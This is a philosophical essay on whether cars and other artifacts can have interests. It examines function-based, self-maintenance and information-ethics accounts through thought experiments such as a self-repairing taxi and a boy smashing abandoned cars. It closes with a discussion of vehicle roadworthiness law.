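Juvshik accepts that the great majority of artifacts have functions, but denies that they must. He suggests that something belongs to a kind of artifact because someone intended to make a thing of that kind and succeeded, and that the features the maker intends may or may not include a function. So a car has a purpose only if its makers intend it to have one or its users give it one.

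Users can do this without altering anything. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, assumes that people can create artifacts by appropriation, as when someone brings home a piece of driftwood to use as a wine rack, or people turn a church into an event hall without changing the building. On that assumption, the farmer could make a hen house just by deciding to keep hens in the car and moving them in.

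Juvshik also discusses an object exactly like his 2006 Honda Civic that forms by chance out of swamp gas. Some philosophers would call it a car, but he thinks nothing is a car unless someone intended to make one. Whatever we call it, its oil pump could circulate oil, and its engine would seize without oil. Cummins could explain what the pump contributes to the object's capacity to run. But the object would not be *supposed* to do anything, which is what Moosavi holds of any machine with no connection to human ends.

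The swamp car suggests that a car has no purpose apart from people, as long as "people" includes its makers as well as its users. A factory-made car that its owner has forgotten, like the tractor in the barn, can keep the purpose people built it for.

### Which purpose step 3 depends on

We can't use Step 3 to work out what is bad for a car until we decide which of its purposes counts. If its present use counts, then what is good for the car changes with its users' plans. A smashed headlamp is bad for the car on Friday, while its owner drives it to work, but no longer bad on Saturday, when she sells it to a derby driver, even though the car has only changed hands.

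What is good for a person can also change with her plans. A violinist who takes up boxing needs something different from her hands, but she chooses that change herself. A closer comparison to the car is a greyhound that goes from a racing kennel to a family. The dog's speed no longer matters to its owners, but a broken leg is as bad for the dog as before. It is hard to name anything that remains bad for a car through every change of use. If a couple share a car and disagree about entering it in the derby, nothing about the car determines which plan would be better for it.

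Defining a car's good by its designers' purpose would stop that good from shifting. But the corroded wire would then be bad for the film crew's car, and the swamp car would have no good at all, even though oil would keep its engine running as well as it would a factory-made car's.

The obvious alternative to function as a standard is staying intact. This probably explains why an explosion seems bad for a car even when we know its makers wanted it to explode. It also suits the car in the museum, but it works less well for the car in daily use, whose brake pads have to wear away to stop it. A mechanic who drills into the frame of an old car to fit seat belts leaves it less intact but safer. One could reply that "intact" means having the features the makers intended, but then neither a hole they wanted nor the crew's explosion would count as damage.

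If intactness is the standard, the rock is also a problem, since the early biocentrists thought it no worse off for breaking in half. Anyone who thinks that breaking up a car harms it must either say the same of the rock or explain the difference. The natural explanation is that the car, unlike the rock, was made for a purpose, but that makes function the standard again. On the self-maintenance account, the difference would instead depend on what a thing does to keep itself in existence, and an ordinary car does very little of that.

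Suppose a museum buys the film crew's car before the shoot and cuts the wire to the button. The cut defeats the purpose for which the crew built the car, but it keeps the car in one piece. The curator has a good reason to cut the wire, because she wants visitors to see the car. Showing that the cut also benefits the car would require an account of the car's good that does not depend on what she or the film crew wanted from it.

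## Whether a machine that repairs itself has a good of its own

If a car looked after itself, we could more easily say what is good for it, apart from what anyone wants from it. Imagine a driverless taxi that measures the wear on its brake pads, orders new ones before the old ones fail, and fits them with a mechanical arm in its garage. It pays for the parts out of its fares. An ordinary taxi gets new pads at the same mileage, but only because its driver hears a squeal and takes it to a mechanic. After ten years the two taxis may be in equally good condition. If only the first has a good of its own, that must be because of how it stayed in that condition.

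Basl would see little difference between the two taxis, since he thinks both have interests. Designers chose the parts of each for what they do, and the mechanical arm is only one more part that can fail. Self-repair matters much more on the self-maintenance account of function, which seems to allow that plants have interests and ordinary cars don't.

### How a heart keeps itself alive

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno set out a version of the account in 2009, and Moreno and Mossio developed it in their book *Biological Autonomy* (2015). Moosavi explains it with the example of a heart:

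1. The heart pumps blood around the body.
2. The blood brings nutrients to the body's cells and removes their waste, which helps the cells to repair and renew themselves.
3. The heart's own cells are among them.
4. So by pumping blood, the heart helps to keep itself in existence.

On the self-maintenance account, a heart's function is to pump blood because its pumping, within a single lifetime, helps explain why that same heart is still there. The selection-history account gives the heart the same function but explains it by what hearts did for past animals.

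An organism without ancestors can therefore have functions, which is what attracted the philosopher Sune Holm. In *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*, Holm (2012) imagines a single cell called Arto, which engineers build from non-living chemicals and leave in a petri dish. They have not programmed it to do anything for them. Arto's membrane lets in only certain substances, some of which Arto uses to grow and maintain the membrane. If damage stops the membrane from filtering, Varner has to say that this frustrates no interest of Arto's, as with McShane's synthetic plant, but Holm thinks it is as bad for Arto as similar damage would be for a yeast cell.

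Basl replies that he can reach the same verdict, because Arto's designers selected the membrane to act as a filter. Arto alone therefore doesn't show that we need the self-maintenance account. But Holm claims that the account has a further advantage, because on it what a part is supposed to do can never conflict with the organism's interest. Exploding the film crew's car would not be the button's function, whatever the crew intended, because the button does nothing to keep the car in existence. Nobody would then have to call the explosion good for the car.

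Holm also hoped to show that organisms have interests in a sense that artifacts do not, and *Teleology and biocentrism* (Holm 2017) reexamines the account as a possible answer to the problem of scope. The account does seem to exclude an ordinary car. Brake pads help a car to stop, but stopping does not produce new brake pads. The repairing taxi, however, has sensors and an arm that keep it in working order, including the sensors and arm themselves. If self-maintenance is enough for having interests, it is hard to see why this taxi should not have them.

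### Where the taxi ends

An ordinary taxi also contributes to its own upkeep. Its driver spends some of the fares on oil and brake pads, and without the fares she would probably let it rust. So carrying passengers helps explain why the taxi is still on the road, much as pumping blood helps explain why the heart is still there.

The obvious reply is that the driver maintains the taxi and is not part of it. But a defender of the account must then say what is part of a self-maintaining system and what only surrounds it. Hoffmann, whom Moosavi discusses alongside Holm, finds the account promising but considers it ambiguous what counts as a biological "self". Anyone who bases interests on self-maintenance must therefore choose a definition and explain why it matters morally.

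The repairing taxi has the same difficulty. If we draw the boundary around the taxi alone, it depends on outsiders for every part it fits, including the brake pads that people in a factory make. That need not disqualify it, since some trees depend on bacteria for their nitrogen. If we include the factory, the workers and the passengers who pay the fares, then a small economy maintains itself, and the taxi is one part of it. Neither boundary is obviously wrong, but if we draw the second, the interest in new brake pads would belong to the economy.

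Another problem is that the taxi's existence depends only weakly on what it does. In the most developed version of the account, which Moosavi describes in a note, a system's activity must be necessary for its continued existence. An animal dies within minutes if its heart stops, but if the taxi's repair system stopped, the taxi would stand in its garage for decades and still be recognizable as a taxi. It would eventually rust away, so its existence might depend on the repairs over a century or two, but it hardly depends on them over a year. The taxi would become unfit to carry passengers much sooner, but treating that as the relevant loss would again rely on the purpose its makers gave it.

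### Candle flames and hurricanes

A candle flame depends on its own activity far more closely than the taxi does. Holm quotes the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who describes how the flame's heat keeps combustion going, turns wax into vapour that can burn, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste gases. Without these effects, the flame would go out. According to Holm, defenders of the account conclude that a flame has norms to meet, because it must do certain things to go on existing.

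Hurricanes maintain themselves in a broadly similar way. Warm, moist air rises from the sea and releases heat as its vapour condenses, and this draws in more warm, moist air.

McShane recounts that the early biocentrists drew the line elsewhere, putting flames with rocks and water among the things that have no good at all. Basl reports that Holm recognised the problem and allowed that we might have to give hurricanes and candle flames interests in the same sense as organisms. That is a rather large concession about where the account may lead. A hurricane weakens when it passes over land because it loses its supply of warm water, so if it has an interest in persisting, passing over land is bad for it.

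Basl uses the example against Holm. Both accounts reject the idea that only organisms have interests, but Holm's gives interests to more things. Basl allows that a candle flame might count as an artifact, but a natural hurricane seems to him clearly to have no functions or ends. He also thinks it would be arbitrary to say that self-maintenance grounds interests only in living things. That seems right. Someone who gives Arto interests because it repairs its membrane can't deny them to the taxi just because it is made of steel.

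One could accept that flames and hurricanes have interests and add that these interests have no moral importance, as Basl does for cars. But this is little help to people who wanted to know whether an oak can be harmed in a way that a rock cannot, since they would learn only that an oak can be harmed in the way a candle flame can.

Defenders of the account have tried to exclude flames by requiring that a system also produce distinct parts, each of which helps maintain the whole in its own way. A flame is too simple to meet this condition, but an animal meets it with its heart, lungs and kidneys. The repairing taxi seems to come close too, especially if it can make some of its parts instead of ordering them. So the condition may not separate organisms from sophisticated machines.

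The condition may not even be strict enough for its original purpose. Moosavi cites an objection by the philosopher Justin Garson, who argues that panic disorder meets the condition. Someone who has had a panic attack worries about having another and becomes more alert to sensations in her body, which she is liable to misread as signs of catastrophe. She also avoids the place where the attack happened, so she has fewer chances to find out that her fears were mistaken. Her alertness and avoidance each help to keep the disorder going in a different way. But doctors regard the disorder as a dysfunction, and nobody thinks that a therapist harms it by curing it.

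García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, finds a similar problem in chemistry. In autocatalysis, the product of a reaction speeds up that same reaction. He argues that such reactions, although not alive, share the defining features of the self-producing systems these theories describe. A theory that counts such reactions as pursuing an end has probably left out something that matters about organisms.

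### From persisting to benefiting

Moosavi thinks extra conditions of this kind cannot solve the underlying problem. The loop that connects the heart to the body is a chain of causes and effects that explains how the heart stays in existence. But we can't infer that pumping benefits anything unless we already assume that it is good for the heart, or for the animal, to go on existing. We would still need that assumption if the loop were more complicated. Bedau's stick, pinned to a rock by its own backwash, is also part of a loop, and it gains nothing from staying where it is.

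A defender could answer that a self-maintaining system provides its own standard. A cell will cease to exist if it does not repair its membrane, so nobody outside it has to decide that it ought to. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, criticises this claim that a system's organisation can ground norms independently of any observer. A flame must draw in oxygen or it will go out, just as a tractor must have oil or it will seize, but it does not follow in either case that anything is worse off when the condition fails. The flame differs from the tractor because it meets the condition by its own activity. That makes it a more interesting physical system, but it does not obviously make going out bad for the flame.

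Suppose the city bans cars, and the owners of the taxi company leave without switching off the repair system. The taxi has money in its account. Every few months it replaces a perished hose or a flat battery and parks again. Next to it an ordinary taxi is slowly rusting. If self-maintenance is enough for having a good, the first taxi is doing well, and will do badly when the money runs out. Someone who looked into the garage might well see it roughly that way. But she might also think she was watching a process that nobody had remembered to stop, and she could not tell from the repairs which description is right.

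The taxi raises the same difficulty for Moosavi's argument as the drug-making bacterium did. She could say that the arm's function depends on what people want, because engineers added it to save the company money. But engineers gave the bacterium its pump for a similar reason. Both the taxi and the bacterium maintain themselves, so if doing so is the bacterium's own end and not the taxi's, something else must explain the difference.

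The way we talk suggests that we see a difference, at least between organisms and flames. *Living systems* observes that we do not say a candle flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself. We might find it more natural to say that the taxi orders brake pads because it "wants" to stay on the road. That could be because the taxi is more like an animal than a flame is, or only because its engineers copied what a careful owner would do.

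### A taxi that minded

Korsgaard would treat the self-repairing taxi much as she treats a plant. Unlike an ordinary car, it maintains itself, but it has no point of view from which its condition could be welcome or unwelcome. When a brake pad wears down to three millimetres, the sensor sends a signal and the program places an order. New pads are functionally good for the taxi, but it does not experience them as good.

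Korsgaard also describes what a machine would need to have more than this. If people invented a conscious machine whose pleasant and unpleasant experiences guided it to pursue its own functional good, it would be an animal by her definition. The taxi would meet this condition if worn brake pads felt unpleasant to it, as hunger does to a dog, and it ordered new ones for that reason. The same arm would still fit the same pads, but the new pads would matter to the taxi as well as to its passengers.

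It is less clear what such a machine's *own* functional good would be. In the 3:16 AM interview *treating people as ends in themselves*, Korsgaard says that tools and other functional objects exist only in the perspective of certain beings. The taxi's function of carrying passengers comes from our perspective. If the company made the taxi enjoy working until its engine wore out, that enjoyment would guide it towards what was good for the company. But Korsgaard thinks a conscious being's functional good is whatever maintains the self it has acquired. On that view, the overwork would be bad for the taxi even if the taxi enjoyed it.

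In the comments on an online interview with Korsgaard by the blogger Erich, a reader asked a related question about what would follow if a being's experiences guided it to act against its functional good. The reader also asked whether a being would still matter if it had good and bad experiences but no power to pursue its ends. Erich suggested, as his own reading of Korsgaard, that a being without this power still belongs to a type of creature that does pursue its good. This may be reasonable for a human infant, but it is less helpful for the first conscious taxi, which belongs to no established type, or for the beings the reader asked about, which are designed from the start without the ability to pursue their ends.

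The company might instead build a taxi that finds worn bearings agonising, but leave out the arm and the ordering system to save money. The taxi could only wait for a mechanic. Its agony would still seem to matter, and its helplessness would, if anything, make things worse. Once the taxi can feel, whether it has a good of its own no longer seems to depend on self-repair, although self-repair may still help determine what that good includes.

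### Interests with and without a mind

In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl (2014) distinguishes two kinds of interest a machine might have. A thing has *teleo interests* because it is organised towards ends, and *psychological interests* because of its mental capacities. He argues that if organisms that cannot feel have teleo interests, machines have them too. Both taxis would then have a teleo interest in sound brakes, but no psychological interests unless they had minds.

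The "yet" in Basl's title refers to the possibility of conscious machines, but he thinks a machine would need the capacity for attitudes, such as liking or disliking what it experiences, as well as consciousness. A machine that could experience colours but had no response to them would lose nothing if we showed it a red square and then left it in the dark. He thinks even a machine that felt what we call pain would not be harmed if it were incapable of minding the sensation. Newborn babies may have few mental capacities beyond sensation and simple attitudes, and we rightly take their welfare into account.

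Basl also doubts that having concepts would be enough. A self-driving car might have the concept of a stop sign in the thin sense that it reliably identifies stop signs. Perhaps engineers could give it the concept of an authentic life in the same way. But suppose the car had no attitudes and took itself to be real when it was only a simulation. Basl finds it unnatural to say that the mistake made its existence any worse.

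The self-repairing taxi can measure wear and order parts without having attitudes, so its behaviour is poor evidence that it has any. With animals, we can also appeal to their ancestry and their bodies' resemblance to ours. Basl notes that we have no such evidence for machines, and that engineers can program a machine to report dislikes. Writing about the chess computers and virtual assistants of the time, he adds that even if they had attitudes, we would have no idea what they were. A computer might hate doing what its programmers built it to do. Similarly, the taxi might hate getting new brake pads, and we couldn't tell from outside. Basl concludes that we would have an excuse for ignoring wishes we couldn't discover, but only until we could discover them.

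He gives two reasons for disregarding teleo interests in practice. First, we usually want to use machines as their makers intended, so our interests rarely conflict with the machines'. He concedes in a note that a driver can use the brakes for their purpose and still wear them out by braking too hard and too often. Second, legitimate psychological interests always take precedence. His example is someone who does not want children and has an operation to prevent them. The operation frustrates the purpose of her reproductive system, but that purpose gives her no reason to refuse the operation.

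Moosavi finds neither reason convincing. People do use machines for purposes their makers never intended, and Basl has not explained why even a passing whim should outweigh a machine's interests if those interests are real. The example of the operation doesn't refute her objection, because the woman in it has authority over her own body. A stranger who wanted to impair her reproductive system for his own purposes would have no such authority.

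To test whether teleo interests count for anything by themselves, we need a case in which nobody's wishes are at stake. Basl imagines someone who watches two chess computers compete, does not care which wins, and wonders whether to help either for its own sake. He answers that we are not in this situation. Self-repairing taxis could supply a closer example. Two of them order the last gearbox in a warehouse, their companies have both closed, and the clerk does not care which taxi gets it. If teleo interests had even a little weight, she would have some reason to send the gearbox to one of them instead of leaving it on the shelf. She does not seem to have one. Basl could accept this, but the example suggests that teleo interests have no weight at all, which is a stronger claim than that our interests always outweigh them.

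### Directing one's own existence

A machine might matter morally without having any welfare. Qureshi and Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview about the moral standing of AI systems, describe how autonomy might give it that standing. If a being can assess its aims by reasoning and decide how to live, perhaps we ought to let it make its own choices, even if nothing can be good or bad for it. An AI system could then have a claim on us without feeling anything. Their guest suspects, however, that genuine autonomy may require consciousness, because a rational agent's beliefs probably need justification and conscious experience might provide it. Qureshi and Wiblin add that even this is unclear.

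The repairing taxi would not qualify on either view, because it pursues the goal of staying roadworthy without evaluating whether that goal is worth pursuing. A more sophisticated taxi might consider the question and decide to stop carrying passengers or to stop replacing its parts. If autonomy without consciousness is possible, we might then have a duty to let it deteriorate, which would conflict with the claim that someone ought to maintain it. Even if the taxi chose to keep going, a duty not to interfere would only forbid us to take away its mechanical arm, and would not oblige anyone to sell it replacement parts.

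## Whether it is wrong to destroy a car that nobody will use again

Suppose Basl is right that cars have interests. According to step 6, those interests give us a reason to protect them. This is hard to test in ordinary cases, because damaging a car nearly always harms a person. A vandal who slashes the tyres of a parked car wrongs its owner, which is enough to explain why we disapprove. To test whether the car itself matters morally, we need a case in which it has no owner or driver and no prospect of either.

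### The last woman and her machines

In *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, Basl imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to shut down or destroy her remaining machines before she dies. As Moosavi explains, Basl expects us to agree that she has no moral obligation to spare them, and he takes this as evidence that we have no obligations towards artifacts.

He modelled the case on the Last Man, a thought experiment that the philosopher Richard Routley published in 1973. In Moosavi's summary, the last man on Earth is deciding whether to wipe out all remaining life that cannot feel. Nobody would be left to miss the trees, but many people think destroying them would be wrong. Environmental philosophers often treat this reaction as evidence that plants matter for their own sake.

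People condemn the last man even though he is just as alone as the last woman. So if we excuse her, the reason probably has to do with the difference between machines and trees, and not with a sense that morality is pointless once everyone else has gone.

That is awkward for Basl, who thinks that an oak and a car have the same kind of interests. If the case of the last woman shows that such interests don't matter morally, then the last man does the trees no wrong either. Basl accepts this, and holds that the well-being of things that cannot feel matters only to the extent that it matters to beings that can. He therefore has to say that our reaction to the last man is mistaken or has nothing to do with the interests of trees. A biocentrist can keep both reactions by saying that trees have interests and machines don't.

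Moosavi agrees that the last woman owes her machines nothing, but points out that this could be either because their interests are unimportant or because they have none. If we grant for the sake of argument that cars have interests, only the first reason is available, and the case counts against step 6. But the case gives us no reason to grant that cars have interests, because someone who denies that they do reaches the same conclusion more simply.

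A person can also have a weak reason to spare a car without being obliged to spare it. The last woman may be free to smash her car because her own wishes outweigh its interests. Basl gives two reasons for disregarding machine interests, but only one, that our own interests take precedence, could apply here, since she has no further use for the car. That reason applies only if she wants to destroy it. If she doesn't care either way, she is in the same position as the clerk with the last gearbox, and she seems to have no more reason to spare the car than the clerk had to send the gearbox to one of the taxis.

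A car may also be a poor example. Once the last driver is dead, it will never carry anyone again, so destroying it may not interfere with its purpose any further. A solar-powered clock would be a better test, because it could keep time for years. Yet it seems no more wrong for the last woman to stop the clock than to crush the car.

### The boy in the dump

Floridi (1999), in *Information ethics*, describes a case in which destroying cars that nobody will use again still seems wrong. A boy is playing in a dumping ground that nobody ever visits, where nobody uses anything or will ever want to. He throws stones at the old cars, skilfully breaking their windscreens and lights, and enjoys himself enormously. Floridi expects most of us to think that the boy should find another game, and to call what he is doing vandalism and think it wrong, though only very mildly.

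Floridi argues that the familiar moral theories cannot explain this reaction. The cars are not alive, so biocentrism does not apply to them, and broken windscreens do not make a dump a worse environment. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, should, if anything, approve, since the boy is happier and nobody is worse off. They can object that the boy has better things to do with his afternoon, but that does not make the game vandalism. A Kantian might ask whether the boy could accept a rule that allowed everyone to act as he does, and he could, because he would be glad if other children joined in.

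According to Floridi, the boy does wrong because he fails to respect the cars for what they are. Everything that exists is, on his view, a body of information, and has some minimal worth for that reason. It therefore has a claim to go on existing, although other considerations can override that claim. He uses "entropy" to mean the loss of form, pattern or content, which is not quite what physicists mean by it, and says that entropy increases as things wear out. He proposes four moral laws:

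- Do not cause entropy.
- Prevent entropy.
- Remove entropy.
- Promote the welfare of information by extending, improving and enriching it.

Breaking a law is worse the earlier it comes in the list. The boy breaks the first law, and he does so pointlessly.

Floridi describes his standpoint as "non-functionalist", and none of this depends on what windscreens are for. The stone in the boy's hand has some minimal worth too. But he also says that a thing's welfare depends on the good qualities it has as a specific kind of thing, and he includes reliability and usability among the properties worth preserving. A car that starts every morning presumably has more of both than one that doesn't, so function may still affect how much is lost when a car is destroyed.

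Describing the position of every fragment of a broken windscreen would take much longer than describing the intact windscreen, so in one sense the stone that broke it has added information. Floridi excludes this sense because he is concerned with meaningful information, but he then needs to explain why an intact windscreen means more than a heap of fragments. The most natural answer is that it is recognisably a windscreen, made to keep the wind off a driver, and that answer relies on its function.

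### Whether everything deserves some respect

Himma (2004), in *There's something about Mary*, objects that if everything deserves some respect, as Floridi's theory holds, then so do boxes, nuclear weapons and heaps of garbage. If the boy ought to respect the cars in the dump, he also ought to respect the rubbish around them.

Himma also questions whether anyone can destroy what Floridi wants to protect. Floridi compares an information object to a pawn in chess, which consists of certain data, such as its colour and position, and the rules for how it moves. Himma takes such an object to be a set of propositions that describe a thing. Breaking a windscreen with a stone does not destroy any propositions, because what was true of the windscreen before it broke is still true of it as it was then. If the first law protects information objects in this sense, nobody could break that law. Floridi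 could reply that the worth belongs to the car and not to its description. Himma suggests that it would then be simpler to say that material things have worth just because they exist. He finds this view more plausible than Floridi's, though not especially intuitive.

In response to Paul Taylor, Floridi also argues that harm and benefit are only the biological form of a more general pair, damage and enhancement. On this view, anything we can damage or enhance has a good of its own, and it has intrinsic value if its existence is also a good thing. Himma replies that Floridi simply assumes there is no morally significant difference between damage and harm. Step 3 of the argument for the car rests on a similar assumption. Everyone agrees that the boy damages the windscreens, but they disagree about whether this is bad for the cars.

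Floridi also appeals to the history of ethics, in which moral concern has spread from fellow citizens to the whole living world. In *Ethics for things*, Adam defends Floridi's treatment of objects partly because it belongs to this trend. Himma answers that the history alone gives us no reason to go further. Extending concern to animals may have been right even if extending it to scrap would be wrong.

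Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, agrees that some lifeless things deserve respect, but thinks they deserve it because of their value to people. A flag has symbolic value, a hammer is useful, and a present from a lover has emotional value. When we take care of someone else's hammer, we show respect for its owner. On this view, the boy at the dump seems to do nothing wrong, because nobody values the cars or ever will. Brey accepts that his view may leave large classes of objects deserving no respect.

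Brey also argues that Floridi's theory makes everything equally valuable, since a human being and a vat of toxic waste are both information objects. Floridi (2008) replies in *Information Ethics* by comparing worth to size. All physical things take up space, but they are not all the same size. His 1999 article had already given people a higher standing than other things, because people can understand the world and deliberately improve it. This answers Brey's objection, but we still do not know how much a windscreen is worth, or whether an afternoon's fun could outweigh it.

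Brey says that we need good reasons before we attribute intrinsic value to things that we do not already value in that way. Floridi thinks that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. He says we should treat everything as valuable until it is "proven guilty", because we need reasons to start hating things but not to start loving them. But if the cars have a claim on the boy, he is to blame for enjoying himself, and we normally want a reason before we blame someone. A presumption of innocence should therefore apply to the boy at least as much as to the windscreens.

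One could also give up the belief that the boy does anything wrong. Himma discusses a similar response to another of Floridi's examples, a baby born brain-dead. Like most people, Himma thinks the baby's body deserves respect. But if he could explain this only by granting that rocks, nuclear weapons and mere possibilities also deserve respect, he would give up the belief. The belief about the boy would be even easier to give up, since even Floridi presents the wrong as very minor.

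Even if the cars had some moral standing, it might not protect them from the boy. Himma suggests that the weakest kind of standing would at least rule out destroying a thing for no reason. The boy's reason is that he enjoys it. Whether that is a good enough reason depends on how much the cars matter, so the example cannot settle that question.

### The boy's character

Perhaps the fault lies in the boy's character rather than in what he does to the cars. In *Ideals of Human Excellence* (1983), the philosopher Thomas Hill proposed a similar explanation for our unease about people who destroy natural environments. He thought we should ask what sort of person would do such a thing, and not only whether they violate anyone's rights or interests.

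Floridi thinks that an explanation based on character comes closer than the other theories he rejects, but also fails. He takes it to be a prediction that breaking windscreens will make the boy a worse person. He argues that we have no good evidence for this, and that David must have practised somewhere before he killed Goliath. He says we expect the game to corrupt the boy only because we already disapprove of it.

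This is a fair objection to the prediction, but the explanation could instead be that the game already shows something unattractive about the boy, such as a taste for destruction or a lack of appreciation for things that other people took trouble to make. That could be true even if he gives up throwing stones the next day.

We can compare this explanation with Floridi's by changing the example. Suppose that a hailstorm smashes every windscreen in the dump. On Floridi's view, this should be slightly regrettable, because the cars have lost as much as they would have to the boy. But it is hard to regret the hail once we are sure that nobody wants the cars. Now suppose that the boy misses every time. He has caused no entropy, but anyone who disliked his game before will probably still dislike it. Our reactions seem to depend more on the boy's attitude than on the state of the cars.

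Floridi could answer that the boy shows a bad attitude only because the cars deserve a better one. This is the hardest objection to the explanation from character. Nobody thinks worse of a child for kicking over his own sandcastle, so we need to explain why breaking windscreens is different. Part of the difference may be that windscreens usually matter to somebody. A boy who enjoys the sound of breaking glass in the dump would presumably enjoy it in a car park too, and we may not fully trust him to stop himself there. If so, we disapprove of him because of what he might do to cars that have owners.

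The last woman helps to test this, because she will never be in a car park with other people's cars again. Imagine she spends her last afternoon throwing stones at windscreens and enjoys it as much as the boy does. Some people will still find this distasteful. Others will think she may as well have some fun, and if they disapproved of the boy, it was probably because of what he might do next. Neither reaction requires the cars to have interests. Someone can dislike how she behaves and still agree with Basl that she has no obligation to the cars.

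### A working car and a wreck

Suppose one car in the dump still runs, although nobody will ever drive it again. If the ability to function matters for its own sake, smashing this car should be worse than smashing a wreck. Many people would probably say that it is. But a working car also tends to have more sound parts and more of its original form, so Floridi could agree without appealing to its ability to function. People's judgement may also reflect ordinary life, where somebody could still use a working car.

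To separate these explanations, imagine that the boy cuts one hidden wire in the working car, so that it will never start again, and then flattens a wreck with a digger. Cutting the wire stops the first car from serving its purpose, whereas the wreck already couldn't carry anyone. Cutting the wire was therefore worse if function is what counts, but flattening the wreck was probably worse if form and pattern count, because it destroyed much more of them. People may disagree about the wreck, but it is hard to mind about the wire once we are certain that nobody will ever try to start the car.

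Some people may still feel that cutting the wire is a waste. Himma notes that people commonly think it is bad to be wasteful, even with their own property, and that this does not require the property to have moral standing. But we usually call something a waste because somebody could have used it. Nobody could use the car in the dump, so the feeling may only be a habit learned from living among cars that people need.

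Himma's example of nuclear weapons can help test this. The last woman finds two warheads, one live and one a dud, and wants to take one apart to learn how it works. The live one will never go off by itself, and nobody else is left for it to kill. If functioning mattered for its own sake, she would have a reason to take apart the dud and leave the live one working. That seems absurd, even though the warhead has a purpose, as the car does, and would have interests too on Basl's account.

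Counting only worthwhile functions would not distinguish the two machines on the last woman's Earth. Carrying people is worthwhile, and killing them is not, because of the effects on those people, and neither machine will affect anyone again.

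## To whom the maintenance of a neglected car is owed

Nobody had any use for the cars in Floridi's dump or on the last woman's Earth, but most neglected cars still have an owner, and other people would often lose something if the car failed. Step 7 of the argument on the car's behalf, that someone ought to maintain it, is therefore often true. But it supports the argument only if someone owes the maintenance to the car.

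One way to tell to whom a duty is owed is to ask what would settle it. If Ann owes Ben ten pounds, she can settle the debt by paying him, and he can end it by telling her to forget it. If she owes maintenance to her car, nothing that leaves the car to deteriorate should settle that duty.

### An owner who stops servicing the car

Ann owns an old hatchback outright and stops servicing it. She keeps it in a locked barn on her own land, where the oil turns to sludge and the brakes seize. She may be careless with her money, but it is hard to name anyone else with grounds to complain.

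Other people could come to have a complaint if the owner neglects her car. A lender may have made its upkeep a condition of a loan secured against it, or she may have promised the car to her nephew. If the car leaks oil into a neighbour's stream, she has to stop the leak, but she can do that by draining the engine, which fully meets the neighbour's complaint and leaves the car unfit to run.

Someone who thinks cars have interests will answer that the car also has a complaint, which we overlook. The example can't rule this out, since it shows only the complaints we already recognise. But loans, promises and neighbours explain the duties people ordinarily accept here, so a duty to the car would need separate grounds.

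### Driving a neglected car on public roads

Once Ann drives into town, the condition of her brakes matters to other people. Section 40A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, makes it an offence to use a motor vehicle on a road when its condition involves "a danger of injury to any person". It is also an offence to cause or permit someone else to use it, so Ann can't avoid responsibility by lending the car to her nephew.

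The same section covers dangerous loads and passenger numbers, so Ann may break the law in a well-maintained car if she ties a wardrobe to the roof with string. Slowly ruining the engine with old oil is not an offence under this section as long as the engine's condition endangers nobody. The barn is a better example of private land than her driveway would be because, according to the online guide *Road traffic law*, "road" can include many driveways and car parks on private land.

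The European Union's *Directive 2014/45/EU* (2014) sets minimum requirements for regular tests of vehicles used on public roads. According to its preamble, faulty vehicles may contribute to crashes that injure or kill people, and faulty emission controls increase pollution. Under the directive, the registered keeper, or in some cases the operator, is responsible for keeping a vehicle roadworthy and fixing defects without delay. If a defect is dangerous, the authorities may have to restrict the vehicle's use until it is repaired.

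The scheme's exemptions also suggest that it exists for people's sake. Member states may exempt vehicles used only in remote places, such as islands with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants, although sea air can rust an island car at least as fast as a mainland one. The scheme doesn't require a test for a tractor left in a barn, though that tractor may need oil as badly as one in use. It does cover certain tractors that can exceed 40 kilometres an hour and work mainly on public roads, because hauliers increasingly use them instead of lorries and the risks are comparable.

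Ann can comply with all these rules by leaving her car at home instead of replacing the brakes, because they require the car to be safe only when she drives it. This would be an odd way to comply if the rules were for the car's benefit, since a car also deteriorates when it stands idle. Parents' duty to feed a child is for the child's benefit, and they cannot meet it by keeping the child indoors.

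The EU is now revising these rules, and older cars have been one of the main points of dispute. Gullentops and Hausner (2026) report in *Roadworthiness package*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the European Commission proposed in April 2025 to require annual tests for cars over ten years old. The Commission estimated that its proposals as a whole would save around 7,000 lives between 2026 and 2050. In December 2025, transport ministers chose to keep the existing minimum of one test every two years, partly out of concern about costs to owners.

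The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, said in *Roadworthiness vote a missed opportunity for EU road safety* (2026) that annual tests of older cars could prevent around 74 deaths and 850 severe injuries a year in the 11 member states that do not yet require them.

Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 2 December 2026. The agreement keeps the two-year inspection interval for cars more than four years old, though countries can still test more often for safety reasons, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections*. Authorities could require an extra safety assessment after a major accident. The Parliament and the Council still have to adopt the deal, and member states would then have three years to write it into national law. In *EU drops annual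 checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal* (2026), ETSC complained that the agreement does the bare minimum for road safety.

The arguments over annual tests set injuries to people against costs to people. Annual tests would presumably lead some owners to repair their old cars and others to scrap them. If cars had a stake in the matter, it would matter which happened more often, but neither ETSC nor the ministers seem to have raised the question. A defender of the car therefore can't cite these rules as evidence that we already recognise its claims. ETSC and the ministers may still have been wrong to ignore the question, because legislators have overlooked real victims before.

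### Borrowers and sellers

Suppose Ann lends a car to Ben for a fortnight. On the second day the oil warning light comes on, and Ben ignores it until the engine seizes. In English law Ben is a bailee, someone who has possession of another person's goods for a time. A bailee generally has to take reasonable care of the goods, and if they come back damaged, he usually has to show that he did.

What counts as reasonable depends on the arrangement. Ben should stop when the warning light comes on, but Ann could hardly expect him to replace the timing belt. When someone hires a car for three years, the contract may make either them or the hire company responsible for servicing it.

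Ben owes this care to Ann, and she can release him from it. If she plans to scrap the car on Monday, she can tell him to ignore the light. He then does her no wrong by driving until the engine seizes, provided he endangers nobody. Suppose instead that he is looking after her cat, and she tells him not to bother feeding it. He no longer has to feed it to keep his promise to her, but he still ought to, because the cat is hungry. Once Ann releases him from looking after the car, he seems to have no duty left to do so.

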